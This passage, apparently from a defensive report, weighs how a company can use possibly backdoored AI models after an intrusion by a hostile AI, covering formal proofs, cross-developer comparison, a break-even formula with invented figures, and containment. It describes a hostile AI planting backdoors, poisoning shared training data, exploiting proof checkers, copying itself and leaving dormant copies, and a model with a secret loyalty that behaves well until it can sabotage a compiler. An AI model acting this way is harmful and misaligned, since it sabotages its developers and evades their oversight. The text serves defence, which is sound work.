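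A proof guarantees only the statement it proves, called the specification. If the engineers had specified only that the output be a list in the right order, a program that always returned an empty list would have met the specification. A proof that a program sorts correctly also doesn't rule out that it sends a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it. People therefore have to write the specification, or at least read it very carefully. They also have to trust the compiler that turns the proved program into a binary. A hostile model might also exploit a mistake in the proof checker, so it is sensible to run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

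This method's main drawback is that it suits few tasks. Nobody can write an exact specification for a good translation or for a dataset without poison. Even where a specification is possible, writing it may take longer than writing the program by hand. Where this method can't be used, the company can monitor a suspect model as it works and block suspicious actions, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call AI control.

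### Comparing models from different developers

The company can also give the same task to several models and investigate wherever they disagree. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, but two good models rarely write the same program, so the company can't just compare their files. The method works best for questions with short answers, such as whether a log entry shows a change to a dataset. For programs, the company can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but this will miss a flaw that depends on an input nobody tried.

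The benefit of comparing two models' answers depends on whether the models fail independently. Suppose each gives a wrong answer in 1 case out of 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1 case out of 10,000. But if model B is wrong in a fifth of the cases where model A is wrong, both will be wrong in 1 case out of 500, which is 20 times as often. If both give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error.

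Models from different companies probably share some failures. Many developers train on text from Common Crawl, so a few hundred poisoned web pages could plant the same backdoor in several companies' models. Developers also train models on other models' answers, as with OLMo 3 and Qwen, which can spread some hidden preferences. Models trained on the same data can also share weaknesses, as those in Chang and colleagues' study did, so answers from two companies' models may not be independent.

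The comparison is stronger against an AI that broke into one company. The AI could have planted the same flaw in another developer's model only by breaking in there too or by poisoning data that both developers used. The company can reduce the remaining risk by choosing models whose weights predate the intrusion and whose developers, as far as they have disclosed, used different data.

### A break-even rule

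To choose among these options for a particular task, the company can compare what a model saves with the damage it might do. Let V be the value of the work saved, L the loss if a hidden behaviour does its full harm, c the share of that harm that checks would prevent, and p the probability that the model has a harmful hidden behaviour that affects this task. The expected loss is pL(1 − c), so using the model is worthwhile if

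p < V / [L(1 − c)].

Suppose using a model would save 10 engineer-days, harmful hidden behaviour in it could cause a loss equivalent to 100,000 engineer-days, and checks would prevent 90 per cent of that loss. The company should do the work without the model if it thinks the chance of such behaviour is greater than 10 / (100,000 × 0.1), or 0.1 per cent.

The threshold varies enormously between tasks. The figures below are invented, with savings and losses in engineer-days.

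| Task | Saved | Possible loss | Harm caught | Use the model if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a user manual | 5 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Writing a firewall rule, with a careful reader | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Writing a firewall rule, with a hasty reader | 0.1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0.002% |
| Writing a compiler, with tests | 500 | 10,000,000 | 50% | 0.01% |
| Writing a compiler, with a formal proof | 300 | 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 3% |

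Even a very suspect model can translate the manual, because little can go wrong. A firewall rule, which decides which connections a network accepts, is only a line or two long, so using the model saves less than an hour. A mistake could let the intruder back in, so an engineer might as well write it. Having the model write the compiler saves far more time, but a bad compiler could corrupt every program the company builds. A proof that the compiler is correct raises the level of suspicion at which the model is still worth using 300-fold, even after allowing for the 200 days that people spend on the specification.

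These thresholds are strict compared with what tests of the weights can show. In the earlier example, a clean result from a good test lowered the chance of a backdoor from 10 to 1.2 per cent. At that level, the company could use the model for the manual and for the compiler with a proof, but not for the other tasks, assuming any backdoor would affect them.

That assumption is sometimes too pessimistic. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of having a backdoor, and the trigger has a 1 per cent chance of appearing during the task, p is 0.1 per cent. But a model with a secret loyalty that chooses when to act would probably behave well on the manual and wait to sabotage the compiler. The company should therefore assume a higher p for the tasks where the loss would be greatest.

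It also has to estimate V, the saving from AI, from finished work. A job that takes 100 days by hand takes about 68 with AI, according to He and colleagues' main estimate, so AI saves 32 days. Somebody who assumed it saves 90 days because it writes 90 per cent of the code would set the threshold nearly three times too high. The rule also treats a rare disaster as equivalent to frequent small losses if the average loss is the same, so a company that couldn't survive the disaster should demand a lower p than the formula gives.

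### Delay while the hostile AI is still active

So far, the only drawback of working slowly has been that it takes more of the engineers' time. If the hostile AI is still active, each extra day also gives it more time to steal data, copy itself or do damage.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to such an AI into two steps. Containment stops it from operating freely, for example by cutting off its networks or computers. Neutralisation then removes the threat, and people should relax containment only after that. If they relax it too early, dormant copies that the AI may have left on other devices could revive the threat. Containment can itself be very expensive, and in the most severe cases Gruetzemacher considers, people might have to shut down power supplies.

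The rule can include the cost of delay. If using a model finishes a task t days sooner, and each day of delay costs D, the condition becomes

p < (V + tD) / [L(1 − c)].

Suppose the task that saved 10 engineer-days also finishes two days sooner, while the AI is causing damage worth 500 engineer-days each day. The threshold rises from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent, so the company could justify using a model it would otherwise have rejected.

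The speed of the agents at Hugging Face is a strong argument for using AI to find an intruder. They took an action every 22 seconds on average for four and a half days. One person reading an entry a minute, eight hours a day, would have read only about an eighth of their actions in that time. Gruetzemacher also lists using AI as a countermeasure among the responses to the mildest class of deliberate loss of control.

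The argument is much weaker for rebuilding. Finishing a new compiler two days sooner does not stop the AI, which may corrupt the new compiler too if the company installs it before the AI is neutralised. An emergency also raises p, because an active AI can still alter a model or its input text. A flaw in a compiler can last for years, while a mistake in a log analysis matters mainly during the investigation.

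A company under attack could therefore have an archived outside model read its logs immediately, while people decide what to disconnect. The rebuilding can wait until the AI is gone, when a day's delay costs only ordinary lost business. If that loss is worth 5 engineer-days, the threshold in the example falls back to 0.2 per cent.
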